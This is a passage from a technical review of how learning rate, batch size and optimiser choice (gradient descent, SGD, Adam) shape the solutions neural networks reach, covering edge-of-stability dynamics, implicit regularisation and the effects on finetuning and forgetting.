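While the parameters swing along u, they keep moving downhill in the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the run stays close to the path of a procedure that minimises L(θ) subject to S(θ) ≤ 2/η. In effect, the learning rate sets an implicit limit on sharpness. The proof assumes progressive sharpening and a single unstable direction, and it covers a limited number of steps. In tests on small image networks and a two-layer Transformer, gradient descent stayed near the constrained path while gradient flow moved steadily away from it.

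Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, simplify this by following only the average position of the swinging run. With one unstable direction, the average moves according to

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². To find σ², they note that descent raises the sharpness at rate ηα and the swings lower it at rate ½ησ²β. The sharpness can stay at 2/η only if these are equal, so σ² = 2α/β, which matches the steady swings above. They call the resulting curve the central flow. Geometrically, it removes from the gradient whatever part would push the sharpness past the threshold. The general version handles any number of unstable directions.

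In the main example, an image Transformer trained with η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and the second largest at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real run throughout. It becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate, which happened more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation is informal, so the main evidence for the central flow is how well it predicts real runs.

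Along this curve, η sets both the speed of the run and the size of the region in which it can move. Only the size of the region affects the path. Doubling η halves the permitted sharpness.

The swings at the edge also complicate matched-loss comparisons. According to the central flow, the average recorded loss is higher than the loss at the average position by the total variance of the swings divided by η. With η = 0.01, a variance of 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the loss. If two runs show the same training loss and only the large-step run is swinging, that run has fit the data more closely. Lowering its learning rate for the last few steps would remove most of this extra loss, so a careful comparison should match the losses after doing so.

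### Starting below or above the threshold

Self-stabilisation explains how a run stays near 2/η but not why it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an argument that holds from any starting point. Let dₖ be the step that the run takes at time k, and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The change in loss is then exactly −(‖dₖ‖²/2)(2/η − rₖ). Adding this up over K steps gives

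Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L_start − L_end)

If the loss is never negative, the right-hand side is at most twice the starting loss. So if the sum of a run's squared steps becomes very large, the curvature along those steps must come close to 2/η at some point. If the loss also stays bounded, the curvature matches 2/η on average.

The argument is of little use for short runs. When steps are small enough to follow gradient flow, each one lowers the loss by about ‖dₖ‖²/η, so the formula is satisfied with rₖ near zero and implies nothing about the threshold. The formula is informative only when a run travels much further than its drop in loss accounts for, as a swinging run does. Many finetuning runs may be too short to travel that far.

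A run can also start above the threshold, as in the product example. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, identify three phases by comparing the learning rate with the curvature at the start of training. In the lazy phase, the learning rate is below 2 divided by that curvature, and the network behaves like its linear approximation. In the catapult phase, the rate is above that value and the linear approximation would diverge, but training moves to a flatter region and converges. At still higher rates, training diverges. For ReLU networks, they conjecture that the highest rate at which training converges is about 12 divided by the starting curvature, and this held in many of their tests.

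The catapult mechanism is similar to self-stabilisation but works in one large jump. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes how the outputs of a network of width n first grow to order √n, which takes about log n steps because the growth is exponential. Only then does the curvature change significantly, falling until the learning rate is stable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of small catapults.

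The theory of the catapult was first developed for squared error, but language models use cross-entropy. In *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved for two-class cross-entropy that large steps lead to a flatter minimum when the data are two examples with the same input and opposite labels. They found the same in experiments on other data that no linear classifier can separate. When a linear classifier can separate the data, the three phases don't apply, because the best parameters are infinitely large. Ordinary text probably resembles the inseparable case, since the same words can continue in different ways, but a small finetuning set that the model can memorise may not.

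### What a flat minimum means for the function

So far flatness has been a property of the parameters, while users care about what the model computes. Mulayoff and colleagues connect the two for ReLU networks with one input x, one hidden layer and squared error. Such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Their theorem states that if SGD with step size η can settle at a solution with no kink exactly at a training point, then

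∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The second derivative f″ is zero along the straight pieces, so the integral adds up the changes in slope at the kinks, each weighted by g(x). The step size limits this sum to 9.5 when η = 0.1, 1.5 when η = 0.5 and 0.5 when η = 1. At η = 2 the limit is zero, so the function has to be a straight line within the range of the data.

At an exact fit, the sharpness is at least 1 plus twice the weighted bending, whichever parameters the network uses to represent f. Linear stability requires a sharpness of at most 2/η. Together, these inequalities give the budget, which limits the weighted bending to at most 1/η − 1/2. This limit doesn't depend on the starting parameters, so it applies to every run that settles.

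The weight g depends on the training inputs. It is largest near the middle of the data, shrinks towards the edges and is zero beyond the most extreme training points, where a large step size puts no limit on how sharply the function bends. This matters for finetuning because the base model's older abilities mostly concern inputs unlike the finetuning data. If something similar holds for language models, stability on the finetuning loss does nothing to protect those abilities.

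### The threshold for Adam and AdamW

Momentum raises the threshold. For the classic form, which adds up past gradients with a discount factor β₁, Cohen and colleagues derive a threshold of (2 + 2β₁)/η, or 3.8/η when β₁ is 0.9. Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, so its steps are ten times smaller for the same η and its threshold is ten times higher, at the 38/η given in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*.

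Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, add weight decay λ. The threshold for AdamW becomes

(2/η − λ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

For a finetuning run with η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, β₁ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, this is (100,000 − 0.01) × 19, or about 1.9 million. Weight decay lowers it by only 0.19, which is negligible.

This limit applies to the rescaled Hessian, in which each parameter's curvature is divided by its √v̂. If √v̂ is 10⁻⁴ for some parameter, the run becomes unstable along it when the ordinary curvature exceeds 1.9 million × 10⁻⁴ = 190. Raising η tenfold to 2 × 10⁻⁴ lowers the limit to 19.

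The AdamW formula seems to be fairly accurate. In Kalra and colleagues' experiments with small GPT-style language models, the rescaled sharpness stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant and rose when they lowered it. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small image network with a range of full-batch optimisers. The median ratio of measured to predicted sharpness at the edge was 0.96 for Adam and 0.97 for AdamW. For plain gradient descent it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased, and for AdaGrad it reached 21. Lee and Lee attribute the discrepancies to the standard formula's assumption that an optimiser's steps point along the sharpest direction, which isn't always true.

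Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam can also regain stability by shrinking its steps, because swings make the gradients larger, which increases √v̂. If √v̂ doubles in the example above, the permitted curvature doubles from 190 to 380, so the parameters need not move anywhere flatter. Cohen, Damian and colleagues studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that at the edge of stability it both adjusts its steps to the local curvature and drifts towards regions of lower curvature. The learning rate therefore limits the curvature of solutions less strictly under Adam than under gradient descent.

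### Minibatches and groups of examples

With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss stops rising before it reaches 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the two equations for x and y. Random errors in the gradient make the swings larger, and larger swings push harder against the sharpness. The balance therefore moves to a lower value:

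S ≈ 2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient error along the sharpest direction. With the constants from the table above and a variance of 1,000, the sharpness settles at 195 instead of 200. A batch a quarter of the size has about four times the variance, so the sharpness settles at 180. Their measurements on image networks agreed with the formula. Smaller batches thus act somewhat like larger learning rates, and an experimenter who changes the two together can't tell which one moved the solution. The formula describes an average, though, and Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed level.

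The constraint also affects which examples a network learns first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images. When a run reached the edge of stability, they split it into two copies and halved the learning rate of one, which took that copy off the edge for a while. Among four tracked groups of 50 examples, the copy that stayed at the edge learned unusual and wrongly labelled images faster, while the other learned typical images and those near the boundary between the classes faster.

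They found that a group benefits from the edge of stability only if its gradient points along the sharpest direction and doesn't fade as the network learns. To test the first condition, they moved the unusual images the same distance from typical ones but in random directions, and most of the advantage vanished. To test the second, they switched from squared error to cross-entropy. The gradients of the unusual images then shrank once the network was confident about them, and only the wrongly labelled images still benefited. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so its size in language models, which have many thousands of possible next tokens, is hard to guess.

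Kwag and colleagues compared the copies when the product of learning rate and step count was equal, not when their losses were equal. Still, the result suggests how two models could reach the same total loss but learn different things. If it carries over to SFT, a high-rate run would fit the examples that contradict the rest of the data sooner than a low-rate run at the same loss.

### Objections

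Sharpness depends on how a network represents its function. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out changes the Hessian without changing the function the network computes. The solutions in the product example differed in the same way. So a sharp solution and a flat one may compute the same function.

This objection undermines the inference from "flatter" to "computes something different", but not the stability filter itself, since gradient descent moves the actual parameters and is unstable wherever their sharpness is too high. Mulayoff and colleagues address the objection by considering, for each function, the flattest parameters that represent it. A step size excludes a function only if even those parameters are too sharp. This is a satisfying answer for networks with one input and one hidden layer, but those are much simpler than language models.

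The evidence that flat solutions do better on new data is mixed. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim a link between sharpness and generalisation. Damian and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved performance on new data in a standard full-batch setting. Kalra and colleagues, summarising other research, report that flatter solutions perform better in some settings and worse in others. One possible reason is that, in Kwag and colleagues' results, the benefit of staying at the edge of stability depends on which examples dominate the sharpest direction.

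Finetuning learning rates may be too low for the stability threshold to rule out sharp solutions. At the learning rates in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the Adam threshold is 95,000 in pretraining but between 380,000 and 3.8 million in finetuning. Even if pretraining ended with sharpness right at its threshold, finetuning would begin 4 to 40 times below the new threshold. This comparison is rough, because the finetuning loss has its own Hessian and AdamW's running averages usually restart from zero. The run could still reach the threshold if the base model's loss is much sharper on the finetuning data than on the pretraining data, or if sharpness rises quickly during the run. Otherwise, any difference between low and high learning rates must come from something that also operates below the threshold.

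If a finetuning run crosses the threshold, the stability account explains why it ends at a different solution, but only partly explains why the model forgets. The swings or the catapult move the parameters far from the base model, which can damage whatever depended on them, as happened to the unused output in the product example. The new solution has to be flat only in the finetuning loss, so its flatness gives no reason to expect the model to keep its old abilities.

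## The hidden-penalty account: finite steps and minibatch noise change what is minimised

The stability threshold affects only runs that reach it, and many finetuning runs may never do so. The hidden-penalty account also applies below the threshold. Each finite step deviates slightly from the gradient-flow path, and together these deviations act like an extra term in the loss. This term grows with the learning rate, so runs with different step sizes in effect minimise different functions.

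### The error in a single step

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the extra term with backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics. Given a method that solves an equation approximately, it finds a nearby equation that the method solves more accurately.

Gradient descent measures the slope once and then moves in a straight line, while gradient flow adjusts its direction all the way. As the flow moves along −∇L, the gradient changes at rate −H∇L, where H is the Hessian. After a time η the flow has therefore reached

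θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L

up to terms of order η³. Gradient descent takes only the first two terms, so it misses the flow by −½η²H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the miss equals −¼η²∇‖∇L‖². Gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

moves the parameters by just this extra amount in time η. One step of gradient descent differs from it by order η³, compared with order η² for the flow on L itself.

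We can check this on the one-parameter loss ½ax². With ηa = 0.2, a step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8. Gradient flow on the original loss multiplies it by e^(−0.2) = 0.819, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−0.22) = 0.803.

The extra term penalises large gradients. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as L, and Barrett and Dherin show that local minima of L also remain local minima. The penalty therefore can't move a run out of a local minimum, whereas a catapult can. It changes only the path training takes, which determines the solution when many solutions have the same loss or when training stops early.

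### The penalty in the product problem

For the loss ½(uv − 1)², with error r = uv − 1, the squared gradient is r²(u² + v²), so the modified loss is

½r² + (η/4)r²(u² + v²)

Gradient flow on ½r² alone conserves Q = u² − v². The part of the penalty's gradient that comes from differentiating r² also conserves Q. The part that comes from differentiating u² + v² changes u at rate −½ηr²u and v at rate −½ηr²v, so Q changes at rate −ηr²Q. One step corresponds to time η, during which Q shrinks by a fraction of about η²r². The exact update multiplies Q by 1 − η²r², so the penalty accounts for the change in Q to leading order.

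How much this matters depends on the starting point. From (4, 0.3) the error is only 0.2, so there is little for the penalty to act on, and every stable step size led to nearly the same place. From (2.8, 3.5), one of Barrett and Dherin's starting points, the error is 8.8 and the sharpness is 28.8, which puts the stability threshold on the learning rate at about 0.07. The table gives the sharpness at the solution each path reaches:

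| η | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.84 | 4.65 | 4.59 |
| 0.06 | 4.84 | 4.40 | 3.74 |

Both step sizes are stable, and both lead to a flatter solution than gradient flow does. The penalty predicts the direction of the shift in both cases. It accounts for most of the shift's size with the smaller step, but only about 40% with the larger one.

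If the network had an older output equal to v, that output would start at 3.5 and end at 2.15 under gradient flow, but at 1.86 with η = 0.06. So the step size can change an ability that is absent from the training data, even when training is stable.

Under the stability account, finetuning solutions at matched loss should be almost identical until the learning rate is large enough to make the run unstable, whereas under the hidden-penalty account they should drift apart gradually, in proportion to the learning rate. The drift should also depend on how steep the finetuning loss is at the base model, because the penalty has most of its effect while gradients are large.

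Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer neural networks to classify handwritten digits at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among those that fit the training set exactly, networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and were more accurate on new digits. They measured each network when its test accuracy peaked, so the networks were not compared at matched loss. They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised the test accuracy of an image network by more than 12%. That experiment is more informative because it changed the penalty while keeping the learning rate fixed.

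### Why batch size enters

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended the calculation to minibatches in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Suppose one pass through the data consists of m batches with gradients g₁ … gₘ and Hessians H₁ … Hₘ. Each batch's step moves the parameters, which changes the gradients of the later batches. To second order, this adds η²Hⱼgₖ for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. In a random order, k comes before j half the time, so the average contribution is ½η²Hⱼgₖ for every j ≠ k.

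Gradient flow on the full loss over the same time, mη, contributes the same amount for each of those pairs. It also contributes ½η²Hⱼgⱼ for each batch paired with itself, and SGD has no such terms. These missing terms are each batch's own finite-step error. Spread over the time mη, they are equivalent to adding

(η/4) × (average of ‖∇L_B‖² over the batches)

to the loss. So the average path of SGD, taken over all orders of the batches, stays close to gradient flow on this modified loss. An individual run deviates from the average. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the corresponding result for a single step, which follows the flow on that batch's loss plus η/4 times that batch's squared gradient.

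The average squared batch gradient is the squared full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients. If Γ is the variance of the gradients of single examples, a batch of B examples has variance of about Γ/B as long as B is much smaller than the dataset. The penalty then has two parts:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B)Γ

If the squared full gradient is 1 and Γ is 100, the second part of the penalty is ten times the first with batches of 10 and a tenth of the first with batches of 1,000. When the second part is much larger, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the penalty nearly unchanged. This agrees with the rule of thumb that the two should be scaled together. Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, was the same and the batches were not too large.

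The full-batch penalty vanishes at every minimum, but Γ is zero there only if the model fits every example. Otherwise the Γ term moves the minimum. For example, with one parameter θ and two examples whose losses are (3/2)(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², the average loss is lowest at θ = 0.5. With one example per batch and η = 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at 0.533, and the average position of SGD over many passes is 0.541. Both are closer to θ = 1, the minimum for the example with the more sharply curved loss. SFT usually stops well above zero loss, so this shift could affect finetuning even after the loss has levelled off.

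Smith and colleagues tested the theory on an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. Without an explicit penalty, the learning rate with the best test accuracy (1/64) was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy. When they added the penalty to the loss with a coefficient of 1/64, a single learning rate was best for both. At a small fixed learning rate, the best penalty coefficient was also 1/64. This is good evidence that, for that network, most of the benefit of a large step came from the penalty.

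### Noise or step size?

Another explanation for the role of η/B is that it sets the amount of random motion in a run. The random error in an SGD step has a variance proportional to 1/B, and when steps are small, the run resembles a particle diffusing down the loss surface at a temperature of η/B. This explanation needs no systematic penalty.

Smith and colleagues separated the two explanations by taking n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. If each small step has size η/n, then to first order the total movement and the random error are the same as for one step of size η, so the temperature is unchanged, but the penalty is n times weaker. Test accuracy at the best learning rate fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, although the runs with sixteen made sixteen times as many updates. The amount of noise therefore did not explain the difference for this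 network. As described above, Mohtashami and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding noise at a fixed learning rate.

Smith and colleagues' argument depends on each pass using every example exactly once, which is standard practice. The random errors then largely cancel over a pass. If batches were independent random samples, the errors would accumulate, and the diffusion picture would be more accurate.

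### Noise that does not vanish

At an exact fit all the batch gradients are zero, so minibatch noise disappears and the parameters stop changing. If the trainer adds label noise, meaning fresh random noise in the targets at every step, the parameters keep changing even at a solution that fits the true targets perfectly.

In the product problem, suppose the target at each step is 1 + z, where z is random with standard deviation 0.5. The exact update becomes

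Q(new) = Q × (1 − η²(r − z)²)

Without noise, the run from (4, 0.3) with η = 0.01 stopped at (4.00, 0.25), where the sharpness is 16, far below the threshold of 200. With noise, r − z is still about 0.5 in size after the run has fitted the data, so Q continues to halve roughly every 26,000 steps. The run drifts along the curve uv = 1 towards (1, 1), the flattest solution.

For networks in general, *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) splits the parameters' motion into two parts. In directions that would change the predictions on the training data, the loss pulls the parameters back, so they jitter within a distance of about √η. In the remaining directions the loss does not pull them back, and the jitter makes them drift in a way that lowers a particular quantity, at η times the rate at which ordinary training lowers the loss.

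The modified loss identifies this quantity. For mean squared error over n examples with label noise of variance 1, the blog post *Implicit bias by large learning rate* derives the penalty at an exact fit as

(η/n²) Σᵢ ‖∇P(xᵢ)‖²

where P(xᵢ) is the network's prediction on example i. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) also concludes that the strength of label-noise regularisation is proportional to the average of these squared gradients. In the product problem the gradient of the prediction is (v, u), so the penalty is proportional to u² + v², which is the sharpness.

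The blog post compares learning rates at matched loss in a small experiment. The target is the square of one of 30 input features, and a network with 100 hidden units trains on 200 examples until its training error falls below 0.0001. Test error was about 0.40 for learning rates from 0.01 to 0.03 and fell only at larger rates, with training diverging above 0.096. With label noise and a learning rate of 0.03, test error fell to 0.01, but this took 100,000 steps, compared with about 1,000 to fit the data without noise. The post warns that the benefit of large steps here is sensitive to the network's width and initial scale, and reports that label noise did not help on a different task.

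Fitting the data takes on the order of 1/η steps, while the drift takes on the order of 1/η², so a short finetuning run with small steps has little time to drift. It is also unclear how much noise of this kind SFT contains. Text is unpredictable in a similar way, but a finetuning set repeats the same tokens on every pass, and the noise goes away if the model memorises them.

### Diagonal linear networks

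A diagonal linear network is the simplest model in which theorists can calculate how step size and noise affect the predictions themselves. It is a linear model in which the weight on each input feature is a product, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ.

The training example from the linear regression problem, with input (1, 2) and target 5, again allows any weights with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. Let each uᵢ start at s and each vᵢ at 0, so that both weights start at zero whatever the value of s. Gradient flow then ends at:

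| Initial scale s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.50 |

All four solutions fit the example exactly, but their predictions for the new input (1, 0) range from 1.00 to 0.01. The solution that predicts 1.00 has the smallest sum of squared weights, and ordinary linear regression also reaches it when its weights start at zero. The one that predicts 0.01 is close to the solution with the smallest sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is typically sparse (most of its weights are zero).

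This happens because the weights grow multiplicatively. At any time βᵢ equals (s²/2) sinh(2τxᵢ), where τ is the same for both features and increases during training. When s is large, a small τ is enough to fit the data, and because sinh is nearly linear near zero, the weights stay proportional to the inputs. When s is small, τ must become large, where sinh grows exponentially, so the weight on the larger input becomes disproportionately large.

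*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact quantity that gradient flow minimises at each initial scale. At large scales this is the sum of squares, and the network behaves like a model with fixed features, which is the lazy regime. At small scales it approaches the sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions, and training is in the rich regime. The rich limit is harder to reach, since getting close to the sparse solution may require an exponentially small initial scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds that splitting the scale unevenly between the layers also pushes the network towards the lazy regime.

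### Large steps act like a smaller start, but not always evenly

Gradient flow keeps each feature's imbalance uᵢ² − vᵢ² at its starting value of s². A finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²gᵢ², where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. This is the identity from the product problem, applied to each feature. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient descent and SGD end roughly where gradient flow would end if started with the reduced imbalances. Larger steps therefore act like a smaller initialisation.

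The reduction grows in proportion to the step size and, for random inputs, to η/B. It is also larger when the loss falls slowly, because the squared slopes add up over more steps. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already found this for a continuous-time model of SGD, in which noise always acts like a smaller initial scale.

A smaller initialisation favours sparse solutions only if it is smaller by a similar factor for every feature. In the example above, full-batch gradient descent with s = 0.1 and η = 0.05, about half the stability threshold, ends at (0.11, 2.45). Gradient flow ends at (0.08, 2.46), which is closer to the sparse solution (0, 2.5). The finite steps reduce the first feature's imbalance to 62% of its starting value, but the second's to 12%, because the second feature's slope is twice as large. The sparse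 solution uses the second feature, so reducing that feature's imbalance more moves the result away from the sparse solution.

Even and colleagues found the same pattern in larger problems. In one experiment they used 20 examples with 30 random features, only three of which affected the target. As the step size grew, SGD with single-example batches reached solutions that were more accurate on new data, while full-batch gradient descent reached less accurate ones. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverges.

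The first step shows why gradient descent and SGD differ. Suppose the true weights are 1 for three features and 0 for the rest, and the inputs are independent with a standard normal distribution. With many examples, the squared slope of the full loss is about 1 for the useful features and about 0 for the others, so gradient descent reduces only the imbalances of the useful features. For a single random example, the average squared slope is 5 for the useful features and 3 for the others. SGD therefore reduces all the imbalances by broadly similar amounts, which is close to starting from a uniformly smaller initialisation.

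Large full-batch steps are not always harmful. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that when the inputs are not centred on zero, large steps can move a network to sparse behaviour where gradient flow would have stayed lazy. The proof uses a stability argument to show that large steps can settle only at solutions with a bounded weighted sum of absolute weights. This result may differ from Even and colleagues' experiments because a shared average in the inputs spreads the full gradient over all the features, useful or not.

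Deeper networks behave similarly. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove that gradient descent on a diagonal network of any depth ends at the solution that gradient flow's criterion would select from a slightly different starting point. The difference is at most proportional to the largest step size, and it is zero for a single layer, as in ordinary linear regression.

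If real networks behave like this, the learning rate partly determines how far training moves from the lazy towards the rich regime. But after long training, a base model's weights are not uniformly small, so finetuning may not produce sparsity measured from zero.

### Where the expansion breaks down

The modified loss is only the beginning of an infinite series in η. For the loss ½ax² the whole series is known. A step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, and the flow that matches it exactly shrinks x at the rate

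−ln(1 − ηa)/η = a + ηa²/2 + η²a³/3 + …

The first term comes from the loss and the second from the penalty. The series converges only if ηa is below 1, which is half the stability threshold. Above 1, each step jumps across the minimum. No flow on a one-parameter loss can do this, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where it stops.

The penalty therefore can't describe the swings at the edge of stability or the catapult. The run from (4, 0.3) with η = 0.2 reduced Q from 15.91 to −1.22, whereas gradient flow on the modified loss with the same η reduced it by about 0.01% and ended at the sharp solution. The two accounts are best seen as covering different ranges of step size. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the swings also contribute to the benefits of SGD.

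The minibatch version also requires the learning rate times the number of batches to be small, because its derivation treats a whole pass through the data as one small movement. With 1,000 batches and a learning rate of 0.01, the product is 10. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. The best evidence that the formula is still useful is the agreement in their experiments.

### Adam

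Most of these results are for plain gradient descent or SGD. Momentum seems to strengthen the penalty. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result that momentum multiplies the penalty by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at the usual momentum of β = 0.9.

Adam can reverse the penalty. In *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) applied backward error analysis to Adam and found a term that involves roughly the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, instead of the sum of their squares. This term typically hinders the gradient's decrease, but it can penalise large gradients instead, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training. A larger AdamW learning rate may therefore push finetuning away from flat regions, whereas a larger SGD learning rate would push it towards them. However, the experiments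 on graph networks suggest that the effect found for SGD persists in a similar form under Adam.

With label noise, SGD and Adam both drift along the set of zero-loss solutions, but towards different ones. SGD lowers the sum of the squared gradients of the predictions, which for squared error is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that Adam stops drifting where the sum of the square roots of those entries is stationary. For example, one solution might have diagonal entries 9 and 0, and another 4 and 4. SGD would favour the second, because its entries have the smaller sum (8 against 9), while Adam would favour the first, because the square roots of its entries have the smaller sum (3 against 4). Adam can therefore settle at a solution with high curvature if that curvature is concentrated in a few parameters.

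*Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that, for some models, no single function of the parameters acts as Adam's implicit regulariser on every training path. The result applies to losses like cross-entropy and a constant learning rate, in networks where scaling all the parameters by a factor c scales the output by cᴸ, with L greater than 2. Earlier work had found that when the learning rate decays fast enough, Adam consistently leads to wide margins, measured relative to the size of the largest parameter. In such models, the kind of solution Adam reaches therefore depends on the whole learning-rate schedule, so two finetuning runs with the same peak rate but different decay could end at different kinds of solution.

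## The case for large steps: what training from scratch gains from them

Both accounts so far predict that a larger step can lead to a different solution, but not that this solution is better. Most researchers have held that it is better for networks that start from random parameters. The usual recipe starts with a large learning rate and lowers it later. Its supporters accept that large steps slow the fall of the training loss, but maintain that a network trained only with small steps does worse on new data, however well it fits the training set. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2024 and comes from image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards, but it still shapes how people think about step size.

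### The order in which a network learns

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of either 0.1 or 0.01, and first lowered the rates after 60 passes through the data. Until then, the small-rate network was more accurate on both training images and new ones. Soon afterwards the large-rate network overtook it, finishing at 90.41% on new images against 84.93%.

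They explain this by the order in which networks learn patterns. To prove that the order can matter, they built a dataset with two kinds of pattern. In the noisy pattern, a straight boundary separates the classes, so even a simple classifier can fit it, but random variation in many dimensions makes the boundary hard to find without many examples. The three-point pattern has three nearly identical inputs, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. No straight boundary fits it, but a neural network can memorise it from a few examples. In the simplified version of their theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% contain only the three-point pattern, and 60% contain both.

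With a small learning rate, a two-layer network quickly memorises the three-point pattern. It then classifies the mixed examples correctly, so they have little further effect on its parameters. Under the logistic loss that Li and colleagues use, an example's effect is proportional to one minus the probability the network assigns to the right class, so it falls fifty-fold as that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The network then has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern.

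A large rate prevents this. Li and colleagues add random noise to each gradient to simulate minibatch error, and a larger rate amplifies the noise. Memorising the three points requires a particular combination of active neurons, and the noise keeps changing which neurons are active. The network therefore first learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the examples, and memorises the three points only after the rate drops.

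Under the theorem, with N examples in d dimensions, the large-rate network's test error is about √(N/d) times smaller than the small-rate network's, ignoring constants and a logarithm. With 100 times as many examples as dimensions, it is about ten times smaller. This holds even if the small-rate network reaches an equal or lower training loss, so undertraining does not explain its higher test error.

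Li and colleagues then tried something similar with real photographs. They added a patch of 7 × 7 pixels to CIFAR-10 images, designed so that a network could memorise which patches went with which class but a simple classifier could not easily separate them. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% showed both. One network trained at a rate of 0.1 for 30 passes and then at 0.004 for 30 more. Another trained at 0.004 throughout, and a third did the same but with random noise in its activations, which faded after the 30th pass. The table gives each network's accuracy on new photographs without patches, next to the accuracy of networks that trained only on clean photographs:

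| Training | With patches | On 10,000 clean photographs | On all 50,000 clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then small | 87.61% | 76% | 90% |
| Small rate | 69.89% | 65% | 83% |
| Small rate with noise | 81.36% | not given | not given |

The small-rate network did only a little better than if it had seen 10,000 photographs, so it seems to have learned little from the photographs that carried a patch. The large-rate network came within about two points of its result on the full clean dataset. Noise alone closed about two thirds of the gap between the two networks. But Mohtashami and colleagues could not reproduce the benefits of large steps with extra noise, so it may matter where the noise enters.

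### Shortcuts in the data

The patch is an artificial example of a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In one version of the MNIST handwritten digits, a digit's colour matches its label in all but 2.5% of the training images. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on eight datasets with such shortcuts, in most cases until they classified every training image correctly. On test images where the shortcut no longer helped, networks trained at higher learning rates were more accurate, up to the point where training became unstable. They also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed some of their neurons.

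Barsbey and colleagues propose that networks learn the easy shortcut first at any learning rate, but that large steps make their outputs grow quickly, so they become confidently wrong about the exceptions. For example, suppose a network trained with logistic loss judges only by colour, with an output of 1 in favour of the class that the colour indicates. If colour misleads in 2.5% of images, those images account for about 10% of the total loss. If the outputs grow fivefold, the same images account for 95% of it, and the gradient mostly pushes the network away from colour. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training correlated strongly with accuracy on the unbiased test.

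This differs from the account of Li and colleagues, in which a large rate keeps the network from learning the shortcut in the first place. The shortcuts also differ, since the patch is hard to fit and a colour is easy. In both accounts, the small-rate network fits the training data but depends too much on a feature that fails outside it.

### A stalled loss and sparser features

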